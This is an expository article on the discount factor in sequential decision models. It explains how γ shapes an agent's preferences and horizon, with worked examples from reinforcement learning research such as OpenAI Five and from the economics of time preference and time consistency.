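# The discount factor in sequential decision models: what it represents and how it sets an agent's horizon

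## What does a discount factor do in a sequential decision model?

A discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts when it arrives later rather than sooner. Discount factors appear in economics, operations research, biology and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback on what it does. Work in these fields involves comparing courses of action that produce long streams of rewards, which requires a rule for turning each stream into a single number. The most common rule multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay and adds the results. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step late, 8.1 if two steps late, and about 1.2 if twenty steps late.

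### The Markov decision process

The standard setting for this rule is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each time step, the world is in some state, and the decision maker (the agent) picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The move can be random, so for every pair of state and action, the model specifies the probability of each possible next state. These are called transition probabilities.

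The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) illustrates the model with a robot on a small grid. The cells are the states and the four directions of movement are the actions. The robot receives a reward of +10 for reaching the charging station, −5 for hitting a wall and −1 for every ordinary step. If the floor is slippery, the command to go right might move the robot right with probability 0.8, up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.1.

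A model is Markov if, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Whether this holds depends on what the modeler puts into the state. Bista points out that a single camera image is usually not enough, because robots moving at different speeds can produce identical images but respond differently to the same command. Adding the velocity or a few recent images to the state may fix the problem.

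A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions if it chooses partly at random. The policy, the transition probabilities and a starting state together determine how likely each possible sequence of rewards is. The discount factor γ helps determine which of these sequences are better than others.

### Return and value

Write r₁ for the reward on the next transition, r₂ for the reward on the one after that, and so on. The discounted return is

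G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The reward on the nth transition therefore has weight γ^(n−1), so the next reward counts in full. Many authors number the steps from 0 instead, which is harmless as long as the first reward still has weight 1, but an off-by-one error in the exponent will change the numbers in an example. When γ = 0, the return is just r₁, and the agent is strictly myopic. When γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

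Suppose Bista's robot is three moves from the charger, so that on a dry floor its rewards are −1, −1 and +10. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. With the same charger and floor but γ = 0.2, the return is −1 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, and the robot would do better to stand still if it could do so for a reward of 0. The two options are equally good when γ is about 0.37.

Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. Suppose no reward is larger in size than some number r_max. Then G cannot be larger in size than r_max times the series 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … Call the sum of this series S. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). Hence, for any γ below 1,

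|G| ≤ r_max/(1−γ).

A constant reward reaches the bound exactly, so one unit per step forever is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter to the agent. At γ = 1 there is no bound. A policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 both have an infinite return, so their returns can't be used to rank them, even though anyone would prefer the second.

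Since chance affects the rewards, the return is a random quantity. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state. Values have a convenient recursive structure. After the first transition the agent faces another discounted sum of exactly the same form, so G = r₁ + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state on. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

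V(s) = E[r₁ + γV(s′)].

The value of a state s is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′. This turns a problem about an unlimited future into a set of conditions that each link one state to its immediate successors. Most reinforcement learning algorithms adjust estimates of V, or of the corresponding value for each action, until these conditions roughly hold. In the usual definition, a policy is optimal for a given γ if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

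### Episodic and continuing tasks

The need for discounting depends on whether the task ends. An episodic task, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze, ends and then starts again. If every episode must end within some fixed number of steps, the undiscounted sum of rewards is finite, so γ can be 1. A continuing task has no end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data center. They describe tasks with extremely long episodes as "episodic in name only" and continuing in spirit.

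The same notation can cover episodes that end and episodes that continue forever. The modeler can treat an episode that ends as an endless one by adding a terminal state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward.

For continuing tasks there is an alternative to discounting, which is to judge a policy by its average reward, the long-run reward per step:

average reward = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

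This formula has no γ, so a reward at step one million counts as much as a reward at step one. Under mild conditions, the result is the same wherever the agent starts, and it equals the average of the one-step rewards, with each state weighted by the share of time the agent spends there under the policy.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that average reward cannot distinguish a policy that collects a great deal of reward early on from one that does not, if both eventually earn reward at the same rate. The problem is worse in a task with a terminal state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) observe in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that every policy in such a model has an average reward of zero, because the rewards after the episode are zero forever. Average reward therefore suits a warehouse,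 but in a maze modelled this way it gives the same score to a runner that escapes in ten steps and one that escapes in ten thousand.

### A two-choice example

Naik and colleagues use a small decision process to show that γ can affect which action ranks best. Only one state offers a choice of actions. There, *left* pays +1 immediately, while *right* leads to +2 after five time steps. After either action, the agent follows a loop back to that state.

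If both loops take five steps and the +2 arrives on the fifth transition, which closes the loop, one lap to the left is worth 1, since its reward comes on the first transition, and one lap to the right is worth 2γ⁴. Going right is better when 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, or when γ is above about 0.841. Repeating the lap forever does not change this threshold, because the laps are equally long and repetition multiplies both totals by the same factor, 1/(1−γ⁵).

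| γ | Value of always going left | Value of always going right | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | left |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | left |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | right |
| 0.99 | 20.40 | 39.20 | right |

The long-run average reward is 1/5 per step for left and 2/5 per step for right, whatever γ is. An agent that maximizes discounted return with γ = 0.8 goes left forever, so it earns half of what it could. Going left is still correct for its objective, because left has the higher discounted value. Knowing the whole layout and having unlimited time to compute would not change the agent's choice.

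The exact figures depend on both assumptions. If the +2 came one transition later, its weight would be γ⁵ and the threshold would be about 0.871. The length of the left loop matters more. If going left returned the agent to the choice after one step, left would earn an average of 1 per step against 2/5 for right, and would be the better policy at every γ.

The reversal can also occur when the loops differ in length. In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a robot chooses between a printer loop, worth 1 per step on average, and a mail loop, worth 2 per step. A discounting agent prefers the mail loop only when γ is above about 0.803, so at γ = 0.8 it chooses the printer loop. These figures fit a printer loop that pays 5 every fifth step and a mail loop that pays 20 every tenth.

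With more actions to choose from, the optimal one can change more than once as γ rises. Kaelbling and colleagues compare three actions whose discounted returns at γ = 0.9 are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. At γ = 0.2 the first is best, and by average reward the third is best, at 11 per step. These returns match reward streams of 2, 10 and 11 per step that begin after delays of two, five and six steps. Those streams imply that the first action is optimal for γ below about 0.585, the second from there to about 0.909, and the third above that. Even the seemingly patient setting of 0.9 is therefore slightly too low to favor the action with the highest average reward.

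This pattern is general. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a result by Smallwood from 1966: in a finite decision process, the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into a finite number of intervals, and within each interval some policy is optimal throughout. Small changes in γ therefore usually make no difference to the optimal behavior, and a small change that crosses a boundary can replace it altogether. For algorithms that simply pick the action with the highest discounted value, Naik and colleagues conclude that γ "actually changes the problem being solved". (They go on to a much stronger claim, that discounted reinforcement learning in continuing tasks is not an optimization problem at all.)

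### Three readings, and two places for γ to live

Whether the agent that goes left at γ = 0.8 is behaving well depends on what the 0.8 represents. Kaelbling and colleagues write that the discount factor can be interpreted as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum.

The discount factor γ can be interpreted in three ways. First, it can represent someone's preference for a reward now over the same reward later. Second, it can be the probability that the process continues for another step, with 1−γ as the probability that it stops for reasons outside the agent's control. Third, it can be a computational device that keeps sums finite and helps algorithms converge, without describing anything in the world.

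Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting inherent when γ is part of the description of the environment, as it is on the first two readings in this list. They call it artificial when the environment has no discounting and the solution method introduces γ. The difference is easy to overlook because the formulas are identical in both cases.

In the two-choice example, whether the agent chooses well depends on what the discount factor represents. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance after each step that the machine breaks down for good. An agent that sets out to the right must survive four such chances before the +2 arrives, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The delayed reward is then worth about 0.82 in expectation, so taking the +1 is correct. Now suppose that the machine never breaks down, that its owner wants as much reward per step as possible, and that an engineer chose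 0.8 because the learning algorithm converged quickly with it. The agent still takes the +1, but the owner now gets only half the available reward because of a setting in the algorithm.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor, γ, as a basic feature of an agent's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter that the user chooses. Definitions of a Markov decision process also differ on whether to include γ. Bista lists it as a component along with the states and rewards, while Naik and colleagues leave it out.

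In practice, the choice of γ can depend on the learning method as well as the task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, holds that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, since it reflects the task's purpose. But it also reports that with neural networks, performance is generally much more stable when γ is below 1 than when γ = 1, even if the true objective has no discounting. An engineer who uses a lower γ for such a task trains the agent on a different objective from the one used to judge it. How much harm this does depends on whether the lower γ falls in the same interval as the γ of the intended objective.

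## How far ahead does an agent with a given discount factor look?

A discounting agent gives some weight to every future reward, so there is no step after which rewards stop mattering to it. Its horizon summarizes how that weight is spread over time. The most common measure is 1/(1−γ), and two others are in regular use. For the same γ, they can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a reader needs to know which one an author means.

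### Three measures

The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the same total as if the agent counted the next 1/(1−γ) rewards in full and ignored the rest. This is one reason to treat 1/(1−γ) as a horizon. Another is that it is the average position of the weight. The nth reward gets a share (1−γ)γ^(n−1) of the total, and the average of n under these shares is 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, that average is 100.

The half-life is the delay that cuts the weight of a reward in half. Setting γ^h = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

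h = ln 2 / (−ln γ).

When γ is close to 1, −ln γ is nearly equal to 1−γ, so the half-life is about 0.69 times 1/(1−γ). Half of the total weight falls within the first half-life, because the weights after the first n steps add up to γ^n/(1−γ), which is a fraction γ^n of the total.

The ε-horizon starts from a tolerance for error. Rewards no larger than r_max keep the whole return within r_max/(1−γ), so everything after the first n rewards can change it by at most γ^n times as much. For this to be no more than ε, γ^n must be at most (1−γ)ε/r_max. Taking logarithms to the base γ reverses the inequality, because γ is below 1:

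n ≥ log_γ((1−γ)ε/r_max).

The ε-horizon is the smallest whole number n that satisfies this condition. Dewanto and Gallagher use it to approximate an endless discounted problem with a finite one.

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | ε-horizon (r_max = 1, ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 11,508 |

The ε-horizon grows fastest because ε is an absolute amount. At γ = 0.9 the largest possible return is 10, so an ε of 0.01 is 1/1,000 of it. At γ = 0.999 the largest possible return is 1,000, and the same ε is 1/100,000 of it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a relative version, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight, which is log_γ ε rounded up. With ε = 0.01, this gives 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999.

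The ε-horizon also depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling r_max lengthens it by one half-life, or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. The other two measures depend on γ alone.

### Why the horizon is not a cut-off

An agent with 1/(1−γ) = 100 still takes rewards after step 100 into account. When γ is near 1, about 37 percent of the total weight lies beyond 1/(1−γ) steps, because γ^(1/(1−γ)) approaches 1/e as γ approaches 1. A distant reward can also outweigh a near one if it is large enough: a reward of R after n steps is worth more than a reward of 1 now whenever R exceeds γ^(−n).

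With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away outweighs a reward of 1 now if it is larger than 2.73. A reward 1,000 steps away has to be larger than about 23,000, and many tasks contain nothing that large, so the idea of a horizon is still useful. However, lasting benefits can outweigh an immediate reward from further away because they add up. An income of 1 per step forever, starting n steps from now, is worth 100 · 0.99^n, which is more than a single reward of 1 now for any delay up to 458 steps, over four times the nominal horizon.

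An agent can also pass up a larger reward inside its nominal horizon for a smaller, earlier one. In the earlier two-choice example, the agent with γ = 0.8 passes up the +2, although it arrives on the fifth transition and 1/(1−γ) is 5. The half-life, 3.1 steps, is a better guide here. The +2 comes four steps after the +1, so each unit of it has less than half the weight of a unit of the +1. The threshold of 0.841 is the γ whose half-life is four steps.

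An agent that ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps can put off collecting a reward forever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an environment where the agent can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on, but can collect only once. An agent that counts the current and next rewards equally and ignores all later ones always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the discounted values of collecting after zero, one, two and three steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it waits two steps and collects 3/4.

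### Step length and OpenAI Five

A discount factor applies per step, so it says nothing about time until someone specifies how long a step lasts. Suppose a robot acts once a second with γ = 0.99, which gives it a half-life of 69 seconds. If an engineer makes it act twice a second and leaves γ alone, the half-life is still 69 steps, but these now take only about 34 seconds. To keep the original half-life, two of the new steps must discount as much as one old step did. The new factor is therefore the square root of 0.99, or about 0.995. In general, steps that are k times shorter require the kth root of γ. (If reward accrues continuously, as with energy use, each shorter step should also carry a proportionally smaller reward.)

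OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, illustrates the conversion between steps and time. The game runs at 30 frames per second and lasts 45 minutes on average. The system observed every fourth frame, so one step was 0.133 seconds and an average game took about 20,000 steps. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes of play. If the system had acted on every frame, γ = 0.998 would have meant a half-life of less than 12 seconds.

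Raising OpenAI Five's γ slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9997, made the end of the game count far more in early decisions. At the first move of a 45-minute game, a reward for winning has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ with the lower γ and about 0.002 with the higher one. The second weight is still small, but OpenAI Five also received rewards during the game for things like kills and wealth.

The later technical paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), measures the horizon as T/(1−γ), where T is the length of a step, and gives a final setting of 840 seconds (14 minutes). This matches the γ of 1 − 1/6300 in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). The five-minute figure from 2018 uses a different measure and can't be compared directly with the 14 minutes, so the table gives both measures for each setting.

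| Setting | γ | 1/(1−γ) in game time | Half-life in game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2018 increase | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Starting agent in the horizon experiment | 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| After the 2018 increase | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Final version | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

The OpenAI team took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). The team inferred that the training process could learn actions that maximize rewards that far ahead. This is plausible, although win rate is an indirect measure of planning. A higher γ also shifts weight from short-term gains such as kills toward destroying towers and winning, which could raise the win rate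 without much long-range planning.

The last part of the increase seems to have mattered little. The team later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. Rerun won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, although its schedule never reached the 840-second setting. The paper therefore lists the change from 360 to 840 seconds among those that proved unimportant.

### A sweep of discount factors

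Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, ran a smaller and more controlled test. Their agents must decide when to stop gathering evidence about a hidden state and commit to an answer. Two agents use the same kind of search through possible observations but have different objectives. The "Planning" agent maximizes reward alone. The other minimizes expected free energy, a quantity from active inference, a theory of perception and action. In practice, it also gets a bonus for observations that reduce its uncertainty.

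The sweep covers three tasks:

- In Tiger, there are two possible hidden states, and the agent can pay 1 to listen for a clue that is right 85 percent of the time. A correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one costs 100.
- In Diagnosis, there are four possible conditions and two tests, each 80 percent accurate and costing 1. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one costs 50.
- In Bandit, one of four arms pays 10 and the others pay 1. Inspecting an arm costs 0.5 and is 80 percent accurate.

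Cooper and Velasquez ran each agent for 500 episodes per task at γ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. On Tiger, both agents succeeded in at least 99 percent of episodes at every setting. The success rates on the other two tasks are below.

| Task and agent | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, expected free energy | 86.4% | 89.2% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Diagnosis, Planning | 88.0% | 88.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
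| Bandit, expected free energy | 59.2% | 60.4% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| Bandit, Planning | 64.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 70.0% |

As the discount factor rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the expected-free-energy agent's lead grows from 1 point to 7 on Diagnosis, and on Bandit it goes from 3 points behind to 22 ahead. It also makes more observations, with the average rising from about 6 to 10 on Diagnosis and from 2 to 5 on Bandit. The Planning agent's behavior hardly changes over the same range. With 500 episodes per cell, the 3-point difference on Bandit could easily be chance, but the 7- and 22-point gaps are unlikely to be. The sweep has no setting between 0.95 and 0.99, so the results don't show where in that range the switch happens.

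A higher success rate does not always bring much more reward, because making observations reduces reward. At γ = 0.99, the two agents' average rewards on Diagnosis were −1.56 and −1.65. According to the paper's main text, performance is robust across the four discount factors, but according to its appendix, heavy discounting erases the advantage of expected free energy. The success rates for Diagnosis and Bandit support the appendix's conclusion.

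Cooper and Velasquez attribute the change to the horizon falling below the number of observations the agent needs. This doesn't fit the numbers well, because the agent needs only 5 to 10 observations, while at γ = 0.95, 1/(1−γ) is 20 steps and the half-life is 13.5. The loss from delay may be a better explanation. Suppose the Bandit agent expects to earn 8 by choosing an arm now. Postponing the choice by one step reduces the value of that reward by 0.4 at γ = 0.95 but only 0.08 at γ = 0.99. Each inspection also subtracts 0.5, so the total loss per inspection is 0.9 at γ = 0.95 and 0.58 at γ = 0.99. When the decision is close, this difference can lead the agent to stop inspecting even though the final reward is well within the horizon.

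### Horizons that grow with age

With the usual discounting rule, called geometric discounting, the horizon is the same length at every step of the agent's life. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives a definition that also covers other rules. Let γ_k be the weight of the reward at step k, and let Γ_k be the sum of the weights from step k on. The effective horizon at step k is the smallest h for which

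Γ_(k+h) ≤ ½ Γ_k.

It is the number of steps that account for half of the remaining weight. For geometric weights, this is the half-life, rounded up to a whole step. Hutter also defines a "quasi-horizon", Γ_k/γ_k, which equals 1/(1−γ) for geometric weights.

If the weight at step k is 1/(k(k+1)), the remaining weight Γ_k is 1/k. This halves when k doubles, so the effective horizon at step k is k. At step 1,000, for example, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 steps. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k usually don't plan more than about k years ahead. With weights of roughly 1/(k ln² k), the horizon grows faster, approximately as k². If the agent instead counts all rewards equally up to a known final step, its horizon shrinks as that step approaches.

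The argument for a growing horizon is that any fixed one will be too short for some task. Hutter's example is that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* objects that 1/(1−γ) is an arbitrary time scale, which someone has to choose before knowing what the agent will face. But a shorter horizon can give better results when the agent's model of the world is inaccurate. Dewanto and Gallagher set aside non-geometric discounting because it lacks some of the useful mathematical properties of geometric discounting.

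A horizon that grows in this way doesn't make the agent change its plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove that plans stay consistent when the ratios between the weights of future steps don't change as the agent ages. Hutter's weights meet this condition because each belongs to a fixed date. In the waiting example, the two-step window moves with the agent, so the ratios change.

Some theoretical results still need a bounded horizon. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to discount sequences that decay faster than a geometric one. This class excludes Hutter's sequences with growing horizons.

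### Other things called a horizon

"Horizon" can also mean the length of an episode. A Dota 2 game lasted about 20,000 steps regardless of γ, while 1/(1−γ) rose from 500 to 6,300 steps as γ increased. Where training episodes begin and end can affect what an agent learns, but it is chosen separately from γ.

Search depth is the number of steps a planner examines before it acts. In their main experiments, Cooper and Velasquez set it to 6 for Tiger, 3 for Diagnosis and 2 for Bandit. On Diagnosis, the agent could still run about ten tests in a row because it searched again after each result. Fixed-depth search in games has the same moving window as the agent that waits forever. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to rarely cause serious trouble in practice, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

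A learning algorithm's time window can be much shorter than the agent's horizon. OpenAI Five's training propagated errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, but its objective gave substantial weight to rewards many minutes away. This was possible because an estimate of later value can stand in for rewards outside the window.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its "effective horizon", which is roughly the number of steps a planner must look ahead to identify the best next action if it judges the positions it reaches by playing on at random. This horizon can be short even when γ is very close to 1, because simple look-ahead may be enough to find the right move.

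METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of ability called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time skilled people take. It doesn't measure how the model weighs later rewards against earlier ones. An agent trained with γ = 0.9999 may fail at every long task, and a model that completes day-long tasks may have been trained with a high γ, a low one or none at all.

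## Does discounting express a preference for sooner rewards?

In economics, the discount factor usually describes time preference, which is how much less a person values something because it comes later. This reading only makes sense if a single constant factor can describe the person's preferences.

### Samuelson's formula and Koopmans's axioms

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937, mainly for another purpose. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, he wanted to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income, and he used choices over time as a way to do it. His formula for the total utility of a spending plan is

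J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x) e^(−πt) dt.

Here x is the rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the satisfaction it brings then, b is the end of the plan, and π is a constant discount rate, not the number 3.14159. The expression is the continuous-time version of the discounted return, with γ = e^(−π). A rate of 5 percent per year corresponds to a γ of about 0.951.

Samuelson warned that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize an integral of discounted utility. The formula implies that satisfaction at each moment depends only on consumption at that moment, so it doesn't fit someone who enjoys a first course more when a second is coming.

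Later economists looked for conditions on preferences that would justify the formula. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Tjalling Koopmans (1960) with the first derivation of discounted additive utility from axioms. One of Koopmans's axioms is stationarity, which requires that delaying two options equally doesn't change the preference between them. Fievet gives the example of a person who is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 euros in a year. Under stationarity, that person is also indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 euros in six.

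If value is a weighted sum of rewards, stationarity implies geometric discounting. Let D(t) be the weight of a reward t steps away. Stationarity requires the trade-off between steps t and t+1 to be the same for every t, so D(t+1)/D(t) is a constant. If we call this constant γ and set D(0) = 1, then D(t) = γᵗ.

### Plans that people later abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found that a person who makes the best possible plan today and can reconsider it tomorrow will generally abandon it, even if everything turns out as expected.

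People can discount a reward by its distance from the present. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. The weight he gives it may depend on the date itself, perhaps because it is his birthday, or on how far away the date is. As the date approaches, a weight based on distance changes, while one based on the date itself stays the same.

With geometric discounting these changes cancel out. The weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is γ in both 1956 and 1957. A person who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will therefore make the same decision in 1957, a property called time consistency.

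Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent's preference between two rewards can reverse as they get closer. The rule gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Lattimore and Hutter describe a common pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. The hyperbolic rule with k = 0.2 per day produces this reversal. Economists often use the rule to explain why people change their minds, and some researchers derive it from uncertainty about the rate at which a process stops.

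| Days until the $100 | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $110, one day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| 10 | 33.33 | 34.38 | $110 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 | indifferent |
| 1 | 83.33 | 78.57 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 | $100 |

The person plans to wait an extra day for the $110 but switches to the $100 when it is fewer than five days away. This happens because an extra day of delay reduces the weight the person gives a reward by 17 percent if it is the first day, but by less than 3 percent if it is the thirty-first. For a geometric discounter with γ = 0.95 per day, the $110 is worth 4.5 percent more than the $100 however far away the two payments are, so the preference never changes.

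Strotz describes two ways to deal with such a conflict. One is to restrict future choices in advance, for example by joining a savings scheme that makes withdrawal difficult. The other is to choose the best plan among those one will actually carry out. He sees "nothing patently irrational" in having the conflict, as long as the person takes it into account. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), however, calls time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. That criticism applies to someone who expects to wait for the $110 and then doesn't. A person who foresees the reversal makes no such error, but may still have to restrict future choices or accept a plan that looks second best today.

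### Which discount schemes are consistent?

Lattimore and Hutter give a complete answer for agents that act in discrete steps. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. The scheme is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the weights at a later age must be a rescaled copy of the original ones. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so it can't change which plan is best. But if the relative weight of two dates changes as the agent ages, then for some pair of rewards, one at each date, the agent will prefer one when young and the other when older.

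Geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme in which weights depend only on delay. In such a scheme, the weight of time t+1 at age 2 equals the weight of time t at age 1. Consistency also makes this weight equal to α₂ times the weight of time t+1 at age 1. Each weight is therefore 1/α₂ times the one before it, so γ = 1/α₂. Strotz had already shown the equivalent result for continuous time.

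If weights can depend on the date as well, many other schemes are consistent. For example, an agent that counts every reward equally over a fixed, known lifetime never has reason to change its plan. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* uses this scheme for that reason. The consistency argument therefore supports a constant γ only for someone who also wants the agent's attitude to delay to stay the same as it ages. It also doesn't favor any particular value of γ, since 0.1 is as consistent as 0.999.

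Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the agent's loss, measured by its original weights, and this bound shrinks as the weights at different ages come closer to agreeing. Rounding errors in γ, for example, can't cause the endless postponement that a moving two-step window can.

### The cliff example

Time consistency doesn't guarantee that a fixed γ can represent every reasonable set of preferences. In Pitis's counterexample, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility to staying on each path forever and to several routes that lead down to the low path. The last column shows the utilities that a model with one state per path implies if γ = 0.9 and its rewards reproduce the first five utilities.

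| Route | Assigned utility | Utility with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Stay on middle for one step, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, jump down at each step to low | 70 | 70 |
| Stay on high for one step, then descend the same way | 60 | 60 |
| Middle forever | 0 | −20 |
| High forever | 50 | −30 |

The model gets the utilities of the last two routes wrong and reverses their order. On both the high and the middle path, delaying the descent by one step reduces utility by 10. With γ = 0.9, the next step of delay must reduce it by 9, the one after that by 8.1, and so on, for a total of 100. This leaves 70 − 100 = −30 for staying high and 80 − 100 = −20 for staying in the middle. Changing γ doesn't correct the order, because the total reduction is 10/(1−γ) on both paths. The middle path always comes out 10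 points ahead of the high path, although it should be 50 points behind.

The assigned utilities describe a simple situation in which further delay matters less on one path than on another. Pitis gives one consistent way to fill in the longer delays. On the high path, successive delays lower utility by 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. On the middle path, they lower it by 10, 8.75, about 7.7 and so on, for a total of 80. Each reduction is the previous one multiplied by a factor of 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path, so a model with only one factor can't match both.

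### Seven axioms and a variable discount

Pitis sets out seven axioms for deciding whether such preferences are rational. They apply to "prospects" (a starting state together with a policy) and to lotteries between prospects.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Two of them make preferences a coherent ranking. The independence axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The continuity axiom requires that if one prospect ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is better than it and another is worse. Together, the four imply that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

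The other three axioms concern time:

- Two policies are equally good if they lead to the same behavior, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
- The agent ranks its plans for what follows an action in the same way before and after taking that action.
- What the agent does after step n makes less and less difference as n grows.

The requirement that rankings stay the same before and after an action, called dynamic consistency, produces the discount. It implies that the utility of a plan before the action and its expected utility afterwards rank plans identically. Two expected-utility scales that rank every lottery identically can differ only in their zero and their unit, so one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. For action a in state s, followed by policy Π, this gives

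U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)].

The constant R acts as a reward and the multiplier Γ as a discount factor. Γ can vary with the state and action. The cliff preferences satisfy all seven axioms, so they aren't irrational just because they conflict with a fixed γ.

Γ can exceed 1 if the prospect's value still converges. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time and then jumps to the low path. Pitis sets the reward for trying to stay high to 25 and Γ to 1.2. The utility X of this policy satisfies X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 · 80), where 80 is the utility after a slip, so X = 182.5. An endless walk on the high path would have infinite discounted reward, but its probability is zero. Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein kept the factor at or below 1 by assuming that every conceivable sequence of events has a bounded utility. Pitis objects that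 an agent needn't assign a utility to sequences that can't happen, such as one in which a chess player makes the same opening move over and over.

### What a fixed discount factor can still do

Pitis also shows that a model with a fixed γ can always recommend the right policy. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let U*(s) be the utility of acting optimally from the start. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, define the reward as

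R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)].

With these rewards, U* satisfies the Bellman equation for optimal behavior. Pitis calls the resulting Markov decision process (MDP) the "optimizing MDP". Its optimal policy is also optimal for the original preferences, and the MDP assigns that policy the correct utility. The last column of the cliff table comes from this construction. The column correctly shows that an agent on the high path should descend at once, which is worth 70.

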